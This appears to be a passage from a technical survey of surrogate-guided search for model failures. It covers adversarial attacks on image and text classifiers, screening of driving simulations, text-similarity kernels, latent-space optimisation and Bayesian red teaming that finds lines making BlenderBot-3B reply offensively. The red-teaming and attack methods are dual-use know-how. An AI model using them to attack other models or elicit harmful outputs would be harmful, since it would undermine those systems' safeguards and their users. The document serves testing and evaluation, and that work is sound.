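The search may have contributed little to the impressive CIFAR-10 results. Each attack began with 10 random queries, and the median total was 11, so for at least half of the images the search succeeded by its first guided query, before it had much chance to correct the substitute. Testing the substitute's best guess without the random queries might have worked about as well on those images.

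On ImageNet, the search had more to correct, and the fitted weight clearly helped. The benefit was smaller when both methods searched coarse patterns instead of individual pixels. In that case, the substitute reduced the average number of queries by 8% to 22% and raised the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 models that had been trained to resist attacks. Ordinary substitutes are of little use against such models, so the team used substitutes trained the same way. The success rate rose from 20–26% to 27–36%, and successful attacks took an average of about 30 queries or fewer, down from 180 or more.

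They also attacked three image-captioning models from 2023, and counted an attack as successful if the caption no longer mentioned the main object. Using MiniGPT-4, a similar model, as the substitute raised the success rate on InstructBLIP from 68.3% to 95.8% and cut the average number of queries from 96 to 13. This test used only 120 images. The method also needs a graded score from the target, while Papernot and colleagues needed only labels.

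### Screening driving scenarios

In vehicle testing, a query is usually one run of the driving software in a detailed simulator. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reports running times from 19 seconds for a parking system to 84 minutes for a satellite. The researchers estimated that a full set of satellite experiments would have taken about 50 years, so they ran some of them on faster models.

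They classified 14 methods for testing such systems. In three, the surrogate discards scenarios with poor predicted scores, and the tester runs the rest in full. In seven, the surrogate replaces the simulator during the search, and the tester runs only the final selection. The other four use several surrogates and run the full simulation when the predictions disagree. With any of these methods, a dangerous scenario that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe may never be run in full.

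Nejati and colleagues then repeated an earlier experiment on a different system. The original tested emergency braking for a pedestrian, and the new one tested automated parking with a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. In both, a decision tree identified the regions where dangerous scenarios were common, and a genetic algorithm concentrated its search there. The baseline was the same algorithm without the tree, run for the same amount of time.

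| | With the surrogate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original: distinct failures | 731 | 411 |
| Replication: distinct failures | 1,733 | 639 |

The replication's totals must combine its ten repeats, since a five-hour run has time for only about 950 simulations. Both experiments support the claim that the surrogate helps find more failures in the same time. The evidence that it finds more varied failures is weaker. Failures counted as distinct if their scenarios differed in at least one input value, so moving the pedestrian slightly could produce a new one. The original study found that the surrogate's best scenarios were better spread out, but the replication found almost no difference.

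Some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. Nejati and colleagues also compared three years of competition results for another tool, ARIsTEO. In 2020, ARIsTEO found a failure of one requirement in all 50 trials, after a single simulation each time, because the requirement contained a subtraction written the wrong way round. In the next two years, with the requirement corrected and the simulations longer, no trial found a failure.

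Other failures come from unreasonable inputs. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) describes an autopilot that failed to reach its intended altitude when the pilot pointed the nose down at low throttle. A surrogate that learns to predict such failures will waste the tester's time.

A surrogate can also map the boundary between safe and dangerous scenarios. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a curve. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the traffic's speed from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, the surrogate, on whether each simulation ended in a collision.

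They chose the runs in advance, either at random or by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each input's range into intervals and samples from every one. With 100 runs in each set, the boundaries learned from the two sets differed by up to 4.5. With 1,000 runs, the difference fell to 1.25. The drop shows that the boundary became more stable, but the sizes of these distances are hard to interpret because they mix km/h and degrees. Tests on held-out runs add little evidence for the smaller sets. The classifier made no mistakes on ten held-out random runs, but a classifier that was wrong a quarter of the time would also make none about one time in 18.

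Two boundaries can also match and both be wrong, because they come from the same simulator. Batsch and colleagues left out radar errors and say physical tests must follow.

### How a cheap simulation can clear a dangerous scenario

Jodat and colleagues describe a sensible rule in which the tester skips a full simulation only if the surrogate's verdict would stay the same after allowing for the surrogate's error. The rule fails if the error is larger in the new scenario than in the scenarios used to measure it.

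In an invented version of the traffic-jam test, a car travelling at 60 km/h detects traffic moving at 10 km/h 20 metres ahead. In a simulator that uses little compute, the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s². The closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres to match the traffic's speed. The simulator's output is a safe gap of 3.9 metres.

A full simulator includes a 0.4-second delay before the brakes act, which its simpler stand-in omits. The tester has compared the two only at closing speeds of up to 30 km/h, where the delay shortens the gap to the traffic by at most 3.3 metres. In a test at 50 km/h, the stand-in predicts that the car will stop with a gap of 3.9 metres. Allowing for an error of 3.3 metres still leaves 0.6 metres, so the tester doesn't run the full simulator. But at 50 km/h the delay shortens the gap by 5.6 metres, and the car hits the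 traffic at a relative speed of 16 km/h.

One remedy is to fit a Gaussian process to the difference between the simulators, with closing speed as an input. Suppose the process has a length scale of 10 km/h and a prior standard deviation of 3 metres. At 50 km/h, two length scales beyond the nearest comparison, its standard deviation is almost 3 metres. The 95% margin is then nearly 6 metres, wider than the 3.9-metre gap, so the rule requires a full simulation.

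The tester can also run a random sample of the cleared scenarios in full. If a sample of 59 produces no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all cleared scenarios are dangerous, though this is weak assurance when failures are rare.

### Combining cheap and full simulations

*Multifidelity search* lets the program choose, as it goes, between runs that use little compute and runs that use a lot. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. Their method, BAMS, treats the score from a low-compute run as the full score plus an error, and models that error with a second Gaussian process.

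One study used 44,911 short recordings of real driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. It calculated the shortest time to collision in each continuation and scored each recording by the 25th percentile of its 32 values. A recording counted as a failure if its score was 0.43 seconds or less, as it was for 1% of recordings. A full run used all 32 continuations, while a reduced run used five and needed 5/32 as much computation. A neural network turned the start of each recording into 12 numbers, which the surrogate used to compare recordings.

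BAMS estimates the probability p that each recording fails. It measures the uncertainty about each outcome as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when failure is as likely as not and about 0.01 when p is 1%. BAMS picks the run expected to reduce the average of this quantity most per unit of compute. Suppose a full run would reduce the total across all recordings by 2, and a smaller run using 5/32 as much compute would reduce it by 0.5. BAMS would pick the smaller run, because its reduction per full run's worth of compute is 0.5 ÷ (5/32) = 3.2, which is more than 2.

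The search had a budget equal to 50 full runs. The first 20 were random and had only an 18% chance of including a failure, but the surrogate could still learn from their graded scores. Sinha and colleagues then used the surrogate's predictions to draw about 2,246 recordings for full runs, favouring those likely to fail. They corrected for this preference when estimating the failure rate.

| How the first 50 runs were chosen | Failures found | Relative variance of the estimated rate |
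|---|---|---|
| Guided, full and cheap runs (BAMS) | 51% | 0.0085 |
| Guided, full runs only | 39% | 0.0097 |
| Random, full and cheap runs | 46% | 0.0143 |
| Random, full runs only | 37% | 0.0570 |
| No surrogate | 5% | 0.135 |

Most of the improvement in finding failures came from having a surrogate at all. Even a surrogate trained on 50 random runs raised the share of failures found from 5% to 37%. Adding runs on stand-ins for the target raised it by another 9 to 12 percentage points, while guided selection added only 2 to 5. Guided selection mattered more for estimating the failure rate, especially without the stand-in runs. In that case, it cut the estimate's relative variance from 0.0570 to 0.0097.

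BAMS reduced the variance about fivefold compared with plain random sampling. Sinha and colleagues report a reduction of about fifteenfold, but their random baseline had three times the expected variance. The formula for random testing gives a relative variance of 0.044 for 2,246 runs at a failure rate of 1%. Their baseline exceeded this apparently because it drew recordings in proportion to random scores instead of giving each an equal chance. They also chose some of the method's settings, including the number of continuations in a low-compute run, using the recordings used in this comparison, so its advantage on new data may be smaller.

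A five-continuation run in this experiment can easily miss a failure. Suppose 9 of the 32 continuations are dangerous, just enough for the recording to count as a failure. With the usual percentile calculation, a five-continuation run detects the failure only if at least two of its continuations are dangerous, so it would miss the failure 56% of the time. Even if half of the 32 were dangerous, it would miss the failure 17% of the time.

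These mistakes are mostly random, because the five continuations come from the same simulator as the other 27. A faster simulator that leaves out the braking delay makes the same kind of mistake every time. BAMS can represent such an error but has to learn it from full runs on similar scenarios, and the Waymo experiment did not test whether 50 runs would be enough.

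## Measuring similarity between texts

A surrogate predicts the score of an untested input from the scores of inputs near it. For numerical inputs, such as a car's speed or a pixel's brightness, distance is the difference between two values, and a small change usually alters the score only slightly. Sentences have no built-in measure of distance, so the tester has to choose one.

Shared wording is a poor measure of whether two texts have similar meanings. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word but mean opposite things. "I enjoyed that movie" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it. Suppose the target labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the score is its confidence that a review is negative. A surrogate that measures similarity by counting changed words would predict a low score for "The film was not good" because "The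 film was good" scored low.

A measure based on meaning can also mislead. The surrogate relies on nearby inputs having similar scores, so the right measure depends on the target. If the target fails on text in capital letters, "THE FILM WAS GOOD" should be far from the lower-case version, although it means the same thing.

| Measure | Two texts are near if | What it misses | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
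| Edit distance | a few insertions, deletions or replacements turn one into the other | how much each edit changes the meaning | edit ball: all texts within a set number of edits |
| Word-by-word (Hamming) distance | they have the same words in the same positions | synonyms, and words that move along by one place | Hamming ball: all texts with at most a set number of positions changed |
| String kernel | they share many sequences of words or letters | paraphrases in different words | all texts above a chosen similarity, with no simple shape |
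| Sentence embedding | a neural network gives them similar vectors | differences that the network ignores | a box of vectors, from which the search picks existing texts |
| Generative latent space | an encoder gives them similar vectors | the same, plus errors in turning vectors into text | a box of vectors, which a decoder turns into new texts |
| Elicited features | a language model rates them alike on a few named properties | every property without a name | a box of ratings |

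### Counting changed words

Word-level edit distance does not reliably reflect meaning. "The film was good" is one edit from "The film was not good" but four from "I enjoyed that movie". The number of texts within a given edit distance also grows quickly as the distance increases. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a ten-word sentence already has about 210,000 neighbours one edit away, and most of them are not sensible sentences. The edit-based version of Lee and colleagues' red-teaming method makes only small changes of this kind. Using edit distance in an exponential kernel can also produce an invalid covariance matrix, which implies negative variances.

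Hamming distance avoids that problem by comparing texts position by position. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use the kernel

k(s, s′) = σ² ∏ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′] / βᵢ)

Here wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the words at position i, and 1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′] is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If every βᵢ is 4, the correlation is 0.78 between texts that differ in one position and 0.37 between texts that differ in four.

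The surrogate can learn from the scores that some positions matter more than others. If β falls to 0.5 at the last word of "The film was good", changing that word to either "bad" or "great" leaves a correlation of only 0.14, because the kernel records only that the word changed. The kernel also compares texts position by position, so adding "Honestly" to the start moves every word along by one place and leaves no position matching the original. The kernel therefore suits searches that replace words within one starting text. Lee, Moon and colleagues allow only replacements with similar meanings.

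Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Think Global and Act Local*, built a trust region from Hamming distance. Their method, Casmopolitan, searches over lists of choices and uses a kernel that is equivalent to the one above after rescaling. The trust region contains every input that differs from the best one so far in at most L positions. Like TuRBO's box, it grows after repeated successes and shrinks after repeated failures. (The formula printed for the ball counts matching positions instead of differing ones, but the text makes the intention clear.)

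A ten-word sentence with five permitted words at each position has almost ten million possible versions. The ball holds 41 of them at L = 1, 761 at L = 2 and 8,441 at L = 3. Because this space is discrete, Casmopolitan cannot follow the slope of the acquisition rule, so it starts from a random member of the ball and changes one position at a time. It keeps each change that raises the acquisition value and stays inside the ball.

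When the ball shrinks to its minimum size, Casmopolitan fits a second, global surrogate to the best inputs from earlier restarts and uses an upper confidence bound to choose the next centre. TuRBO instead restarts at random.

Adding the trust region to the kernel helped only slightly on a simulated pest-control problem with 25 decisions and five options for each. It helped more when Wan and colleagues extended the problem to 80 decisions. They did not test the method on text, where each position may have thousands of options unless the tester restricts them.

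### Counting shared sequences

A string kernel compares texts by the sequences they have in common, wherever those sequences occur. Moss, Beck and colleagues (2020), in *BOSS*, use one that also counts sequences with gaps. Each occurrence of a sequence u contributes

λ_m^(length of u) × λ_g^(number of symbols skipped)

where λ_m and λ_g are between 0 and 1. For each sequence, the kernel adds up these contributions within each text and multiplies the two totals together. It then sums over all sequences up to a chosen length and rescales the result so that every text has a similarity of 1 with itself.

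The kernel can compare texts as sequences of letters or of words. The examples here use sequences of up to two words, with λ_m = 1 and λ_g = 0.5. "The film was good" has a similarity of 0.80 with "The film was not good" and 0 with "I enjoyed that movie". Inserting "not" halves the weight of "was … good" but does not remove it. Word order has some effect, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a similarity of 0.87 rather than 1, although they contain the same words.

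One of the BOSS experiments searched for binary strings with as many copies as possible of the pattern 1, 0, any two digits, 1. After 25 steps, searches with the string kernel averaged 98 out of 100, compared with 64 for a kernel that counts only unbroken sequences and 56 for random strings. This test favours the string kernel, because the score counts patterns and so does the kernel. A search through 250,000 molecules written as text strings is better evidence. In that search, only the string kernel explored efficiently, while surrogates built on vectors from two autoencoders did poorly.

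The kernel has only two parameters to fit, which helps when only a few dozen queries are available. But comparing two lines of 200 letters takes on the order of 200,000 operations even with an efficient algorithm, and a large pool requires many comparisons. Using words instead of letters as symbols reduces the computation because it makes the sequences much shorter.

Moss, Beck and colleagues search strings directly, so they never have to turn vectors into text. A genetic algorithm alters and recombines strings, keeps those with high acquisition values, and queries the target only on the string with the highest value. If a formal grammar defines the valid strings, the algorithm can make only changes that the grammar allows. Where the rules are too complex to write down, as they are for English, Moss and colleagues recommend ranking a random sample of valid strings instead.

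### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers often train these models *contrastively*, which teaches them to give similar inputs nearby vectors (*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, 2026). The nine such models in that paper have 23 million to 335 million parameters, so embedding a text usually takes far less compute than querying a large chatbot.

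Embeddings can place "I enjoyed that movie" close to "The film was good", which the word-based measures cannot. They handle negation less reliably. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares each sentence with a negated copy and with a "fuzzed" copy, which is changed in ways that should preserve its meaning. A good embedding should place the negated copy farther from the original than the fuzzed one. One model mostly did, though the distances for the two kinds of copy overlapped. FastText, an older method based on word vectors, placed the fuzzed copy farther away instead. The two kinds of copy also became harder to separate as sentences got longer.

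Nearby vectors can also produce very different behaviour. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) searched for small changes to the word vectors that image models take as input, and found points near the vector for any word that made the models produce or recognise something unrelated. An image generator drew a red vase when given a point whose closest word was "cat". Such points may be rare, since an optimiser was used to find them, but an adversarial search is also an optimiser and could find them too.

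The length of the vectors is another obstacle when queries are few. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding by Elicitation* that a surrogate fitted to a handful of results in thousands of dimensions predicts almost nothing. Standard ways of shortening the vectors don't solve this, because they keep the directions in which texts vary most, which may be unrelated to the score. Their argument concerns budgets of about 30 queries, but Lee and colleagues (2023) used sentence embeddings successfully with budgets in the thousands.

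### Turning vectors back into sentences

An embedding is enough for choosing among existing texts. In *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization* (2022), a neural network maps inputs to the positions the surrogate uses, but the search always picks a real input.

The search also needs a decoder to turn vectors into new texts. Almost no point in an embedding space is the exact position of a sentence, so the decoder has to produce text even for points that match no sentence. An *autoencoder* combines an encoder, which turns text into a vector, with a decoder trained to recover the text. *SPARTA* (2025) used a text autoencoder called SONAR to search for paraphrases that expose weaknesses in models that mark out objects in images. *GASP*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, applied latent-space search to language models.

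The decoded text may be unusable, or may not correspond to the region being searched. Moss, Beck and colleagues describe "dead" areas whose points decode to invalid strings. When they encoded and decoded their starting strings, they rarely got the same strings back, and the results were less varied than the originals. Searches using two autoencoders for arithmetic expressions did worse than random search.

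Newer autoencoders make fewer such errors but still add noise. Maus, Moore and colleagues (2022) compared two autoencoders for molecules in *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs*. One recovered the original molecule 91% of the time, and the other 77%. The researchers also decoded the same point 20 times with each autoencoder and scored the results from 0 to 1. The standard deviation averaged 0.04 for the first autoencoder and 0.10 for the second. The scorer was deterministic, so this variation came from the decoding.

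The tester can catch some decoding errors without querying the target by encoding each decoded sentence again and ranking the sentences by the surrogate's predictions at their new positions. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 0.9 at a point z, and the decoder turns z into a sentence. If the encoder places that sentence at another point, where the surrogate predicts 0.2, the sentence is probably not the promising input that the search was meant to find. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) provides related evidence from a different task. It found that a model reasoning in sentence vectors withstood noise better when it decoded each vector to language and encoded it again.

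### How LOL-BO aligns distance with the score

Ordinary training teaches an autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs, but not to place inputs with similar scores close together. A small step in latent space can therefore produce a very different input, so there is no reason to expect a trust region to work. Maus and colleagues address this with LOL-BO, which trains the autoencoder and the surrogate together.

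1. *Train the autoencoder* on a large set of inputs without scores.
2. *Encode the inputs that have scores*, and fit a Gaussian process to their vectors.
3. *Search a box* around the vector of the best input, using TuRBO's rules. Decode the chosen vectors and query the target.
4. *After ten failures in a row, retrain both models together.* The training objective adds two terms. One rewards the Gaussian process for explaining the scores from the vectors, and the other rewards the autoencoder for recovering its inputs.
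5. *Encode the tested inputs again* and move the box to the best input's new position.

The first term in step 4 changes the distances between inputs. Suppose two inputs score 0.9 and 0.1 but lie 0.2 apart, under a kernel with a length scale and standard deviation of 1. Under the Gaussian process, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.8 is four standard deviations. If the encoder moves them to a distance of 1, the same difference is only 0.9 standard deviations. Training therefore pushes the two inputs apart, while the second term keeps the decoder able to recover them.

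Maus and colleagues checked the result on one molecule with a score of 0.94. They decoded 100 random points from a box with sides of 5 around its vector. The average score was 0.34 in the original latent space and 0.91 after joint training. This increase doesn't prove that the space became smoother, because training may have stretched the space, so that a box of the same size covered less of it, or the decoder may have started returning the same few molecules throughout the box.

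The search results are stronger evidence. In a task to find molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor, where lower scores are better, LOL-BO reached −15.4 after 5,000 queries. TuRBO in the fixed latent space reached −13.0, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation stayed at −12.6. A genetic algorithm without a surrogate did best, at −16.5, though it was behind LOL-BO after 1,000 queries.

These budgets don't count the 10,000 already-scored molecules that every molecular search with a surrogate began with. For a slow chatbot, scoring that many inputs could exceed the entire query budget.

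The original autoencoder could recover only 1% of the 128 best molecules that LOL-BO found, compared with 89% after joint training. These molecules were unlike anything in the original training data. If a chatbot's failures are similarly unusual, a fixed text autoencoder may be unable to produce them. Retraining also lets the search move far from realistic inputs. On one task, LOL-BO raised the record for latent-space methods from 26 to 545, but Maus and colleagues call the molecules it found unrealistic.

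Researchers still disagree about how closely to tie the generator to the surrogate. *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* (2023) notes that the surrogate works on vectors while the scores belong to the decoded inputs, and tries to make distances between vectors match differences between scores. According to *In-Context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a 2025 method called COWBOYS is based on the opposite view, that the generator and the surrogate should be more separate. LOL-BO's own tests used molecules and arithmetic expressions, not sentences.

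### Features named during the search

Lin and colleagues replace the long embedding with a few properties that a language model names as the results come in. Their method, ReElicit, improves *system prompts*, the standing instructions developers give a chatbot.

1. *Name the features.* A language model sees the prompts tested so far with their scores, and proposes several sets of properties that might explain the differences. For a task about detecting sarcasm, one property was how explicitly the prompt lists cues such as exaggeration or a mocking tone.
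2. *Rate the prompts.* In a separate step, without seeing the scores, the language model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each property.
3. *Choose a set.* ReElicit keeps the set whose ratings best predict held-out scores. The previous round's set also competes.
4. *Choose target ratings.* A Gaussian process and an acquisition rule pick the combination of ratings to try next.
5. *Write the prompt.* The language model writes a prompt to match those ratings, rates it, and revises it to close the largest gaps.

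The chosen sets usually had two or three features, few enough to search the whole space of ratings with a Gaussian process and no trust region. ReElicit also has a decoding problem, but the tester can measure it. If the target rating is 0.8 and the new prompt gets 0.5, the gap is 0.3. Prompts with smaller gaps were more likely to improve on the best score.

Each search had 30 evaluations, and each evaluation measured a small language model's accuracy on hundreds of questions. Across ten tasks and 30 repeats, ReElicit matched or beat each of four other methods in 78% to 85% of comparisons. The margins were mostly small. ReElicit had the highest average accuracy on four tasks and tied for the highest on a fifth. Its clearest lead was on evaluating logical expressions, with 76.8% accuracy against 71.9% for the next-best method.

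The surrogate accounts for little of this. Replacing the guided choice of ratings with a random choice lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and skipping the revisions lowered it by 0.9. Keeping the first set of features throughout lowered it by 0.3, which could be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also bound the error that imperfect features can add. Suppose these features place every text within η of its position in an ideal feature space. A text whose score is within δ of the best according to the imperfect features is then within δ + 2BLη of the true best, where B limits how complex the score is and L limits how quickly the kernel's representation changes with position. With B = L = 1 and η = 0.1, imperfect features add at most 0.2 to the gap. The bound is a reason to want good features, but the tester doesn't know η and so can't use it to check whether a particular set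 is good.

An evaluator looking for failures could instead ask the language model for features of user messages, such as how indirect a question is. The main risk is that a failure depends on a feature the language model did not name. The surrogate would then treat two messages with identical ratings as the same, even if only one causes a failure.

### A check on held-out scores

An evaluator can test any of these measures before relying on it, using scores from the queries that start the search:

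1. Hide the score of one text.
2. Predict it from the other texts' scores, using either the surrogate or the average score of the nearest neighbours.
3. Predict it again using the plain average of all the other scores, which ignores similarity.
4. Repeat for every text, and divide the total squared error from step 2 by the total from step 3.

A ratio below 1 means that the measure carries some information about the scores. Suppose four texts have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If the measure pairs the two low scores and the two high ones, predicting each score from its nearest neighbour gives a ratio of 0.045. If it pairs 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.8, the ratio is 2.25, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the measure.

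Predicting a text's score from a single neighbour is a demanding test of similarity. If the scores of the text and its k nearest neighbours all have pairwise correlation ρ, the expected ratio is about (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k). One neighbour therefore predicts better than the average score only if ρ exceeds 0.5, while five neighbours do so once ρ exceeds 0.17. A well-fitted Gaussian process avoids this problem because it gives neighbours less weight when the correlation is weak.

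Small samples can give a low ratio by luck. To check, the evaluator can shuffle the scores among the texts many times and recalculate the ratio each time. If the real ratio is lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, luck is unlikely to explain it. Near-copies make any measure look good, so the evaluator should hide all near-copies of a text together.

Someone who tries several measures, as Huang and colleagues did with features for ProEval, should confirm the best one on new queries, because the lowest of several ratios is partly luck. ReElicit's reported errors have this weakness. They are lower than the plain average's, but Lin and colleagues used the same errors to select the features, and the language model had already been given the held-out scores when it proposed those features. Predicting the scores of the next batch before running it would be a cleaner test.

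The check needs graded scores, because a small random sample of pass/fail verdicts may contain no failures, which would leave nothing to predict. If the target samples its answers, noise limits how low the ratio can go. When half the variation in scores comes from noise, even a perfect measure gives a ratio of 0.5.

Predictions may be poor near the threshold, where the search will make its queries, even if the ratio is good on ordinary texts. The evaluator can calculate the ratio separately for the highest-scoring texts.

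Some evidence suggests that more accurate predictions accompany better searches. Maus and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 molecules using each of their two autoencoders. The autoencoder that gave better predictions on all three test tasks also gave better searches, although it also decoded more accurately. If no similarity measure predicts better than the plain average, a surrogate has nothing to learn from neighbouring texts, and the evaluator can skip fitting one.

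## Selecting and editing texts from a pool

Researchers at Seoul National University have used both word-by-word distance and sentence embeddings to search for inputs that make models fail. In 2022, Lee, Moon and colleagues changed words in a given text until a classifier mislabelled it. In 2023, a team with Lee again as lead author searched large pools of user lines for ones that made a chatbot respond offensively, and edited the most promising lines.

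### Changing words to fool a classifier

The 2022 attack starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly. Each word has a list of permitted substitutes with similar meanings. As in the image attacks, the score is the classifier's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the correct label, so the attack succeeds when the score is zero or above.

Most earlier attacks were greedy. They ranked the words by importance once, then worked down the list, replacing each word at most once. With five options at each of ten positions, a greedy attack can reach only 41 of the almost ten million possible versions. Lee, Moon and colleagues let the search reach any of them. Their surrogate uses the Hamming kernel, which has a parameter β for each position and so learns which positions matter.

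1. *Divide the text into blocks* of 40 words, or 20 amino acids for proteins.
2. *Rank the blocks* by how much the score changes when the attack deletes each one.
3. *Search one block at a time.* The candidates differ by one word from the best text so far. The attack takes the 100 with the highest expected improvement and queries four that differ from one another.
4. *Fit the surrogate only to queries from the same block.* Queries that changed other blocks left this one alone, so they contain no information about its words. If the block has too many past queries, the attack keeps a spread-out subset.
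5. *Rank the blocks again* by the sum of 1/β over their positions, and make another pass if no version has fooled the classifier. A position with β = 0.5 counts eight times as much as one with β = 4.
6. *Reduce the edits.* Once a version succeeds, look within two word changes of it for another that also succeeds but differs less from the original. Stop after a set number of queries, between 20 and 200, without an improvement.

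The table shows some results on 500 texts or proteins per dataset. Both methods in each comparison use the same lists of substitutes. PWWS and TextFooler are greedy, while PSO, a particle swarm method, searches all combinations.

| Data and target | Other method | Success: other | Success: Bayesian | Queries: other | Queries: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, BERT-base | PWWS | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |
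| News topics, BERT-base | TextFooler | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| News topics, BERT-base | PSO | 67.2% | 70.8% | 65,860 | 5,176 |
| Restaurant reviews, BERT-large | TextFooler | 68.8% | 93.9% | 924 | 548 |
| Film reviews, BERT-base | PWWS | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,672 | 449 |
| Film reviews, BERT-base | PSO | 100% | 100% | 113,343 | 352 |
| Enzyme or not, AWD-LSTM | TextFooler | 83.8% | 99.8% | 619 | 285 |

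When PSO and the surrogate-guided method could reach the same texts, their success rates were nearly equal, but PSO used roughly 10 to 320 times as many queries. The surrogate-guided method's larger search space therefore probably explains much of why it succeeds more often than greedy attacks, while the surrogate keeps the number of queries manageable.

Step 6, which reduces the edits, accounts for much of the query count. Against BERT-base on news topics, the attack with PWWS's word lists averaged 124 queries without step 6 and 217 with it. The trade-off is clearer for proteins. On one enzyme task with blocks of 80 amino acids, the attack averaged 57 queries without step 6 but changed 25.1% of the sequence. Adding the step cut the change to 2.6% and raised the average to 403 queries. A tester who doesn't mind large edits can skip it.

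Querying varied batches also helped. Against an LSTM (an older type of neural network) that classified news topics, the attack succeeded on 83.2% of texts with varied batches, 74.3% with the four highest-ranked candidates and 73.5% with one query at a time. Querying one at a time did worst even though each choice could use all earlier results, possibly because expected improvement by itself explored too little. Against BERT-base, the three versions were within two percentage points of one another.

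The substitutes do not always preserve meaning. One successful attack changed "the best massage" to "the allright massaging", and the classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. A human reader might also find the new review less positive.

### Measuring repetition with Self-BLEU

Lee and colleagues measure the overlap between failures with *Self-BLEU*, which is based on BLEU, a machine-translation measure that compares a text with one or more reference texts. Their version of BLEU multiplies the share of the text's words that appear in the references by the share of its two-word sequences that do, then takes the square root, with a penalty if the text is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU is the average of these scores across a set of texts, with each text compared against all the others. It ranges from 0 to 100, and a lower score means less repetition.

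For example, compare "the film was good" with "I liked the film". Two of the four words and one of the three word pairs match, so BLEU is √(0.5 × 0.33) = 0.41, or 41 on this scale. Adding "the film was long" as a second reference raises the matches to three words and two pairs, and BLEU to 71. Larger sets therefore tend to look more repetitive. To compare methods that find different numbers of failures, Lee and colleagues calculate Self-BLEU on 100 randomly chosen failures and average over 100 such samples.

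Self-BLEU measures shared wording, so several paraphrases of one insult can score as varied. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore reports it alongside a measure based on sentence embeddings.

### Selecting lines

Lee and colleagues call their method *Bayesian red teaming*. It looks for lines u with a high value of

f(u) − λg(u)

Here f(u) is the target's score on line u, g(u) is the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far with u added, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. Only f requires a query to the target, so the surrogate predicts f and the program then subtracts the penalty, λg(u). Suppose λ is 0.3 and g runs from 0 to 1. A line with a predicted f of 0.6 and a g of 0.9 scores 0.33 after the penalty, while one with a predicted f of 0.5 and a g of 0.3 scores 0.41. If the surrogate is equally uncertain about both, the search ranks the less repetitive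 line higher.

1. *Query 50 random lines.* On the pool where 0.8% of lines fail, these 50 include no failure about two times in three, so the surrogate usually has to start from graded scores of safe replies.
2. *Fit a Gaussian process* to the sentence embeddings of up to 1,000 past queries.
3. *Rank the rest of the pool* by expected improvement, including the penalty, and keep the top 200.
4. *Choose a batch of ten.* Start with the top-ranked line. Then repeatedly add the line that most increases the determinant of the surrogate's covariance matrix for the batch. For two lines with variance 1, the determinant is 0.19 if their scores have a correlation of 0.9 and 0.96 if the correlation is 0.2, so the rule avoids near-copies.
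5. *Adjust λ.* Raise it by 1% if the failures found so far are more repetitive than a chosen target, and lower it by about 1% if they are more than one point below the target.

After the first line in each batch, the method chooses the other nine from the top 200 for variety alone.

In the chatbot tests, Lee and colleagues set their method's Self-BLEU target 0.1 below the score of a competing method. The failures their method found were usually slightly less repetitive than the other method's because it adjusted λ to meet this target. The useful finding is that it still found more failures.

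### Editing the selected lines

The editing version may replace up to three words in each line. The language model RoBERTa-large generates up to 40 replacements for each word, and the program keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original. The replacements need not preserve the line's meaning.

With 40 replacement options per word, a ten-word line has about 7.8 million versions that differ from it in at most three words, too many to evaluate for every line in the pool. Lee and colleagues divide the search between two Gaussian processes.

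The *selector* predicts how high a line could score after editing. If a line's edited version scored 0.4, the selector is trained to predict 0.4 for the original, even if the original would have scored −0.5. The *editor* is trained on the edited lines themselves. For each line that the selector chooses, it finds the single replacement with the highest expected improvement, applies it, then repeats the process twice. This takes about 1,200 predictions for the ten-word line. Only the final version goes to the target, so editing uses no more queries than selection alone.

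A small edit can have a large effect. When asked what it would bring to a desert island, BlenderBot-3B answered food and water. When the editor replaced "bring" with "grab", it answered that it would grab a gun.

### Results on BlenderBot-3B

Lee and colleagues used six pools of lines. Two were written by language models (Bloom and OPT-66B), and four came from collections of conversations, including Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD). Each search had 20,000 queries. The table shows the share that produced a failure, according to the classifier.

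| Pool | Lines | Random | Selection | Selection and editing | Most that selection could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | about 40% |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% | 100% |
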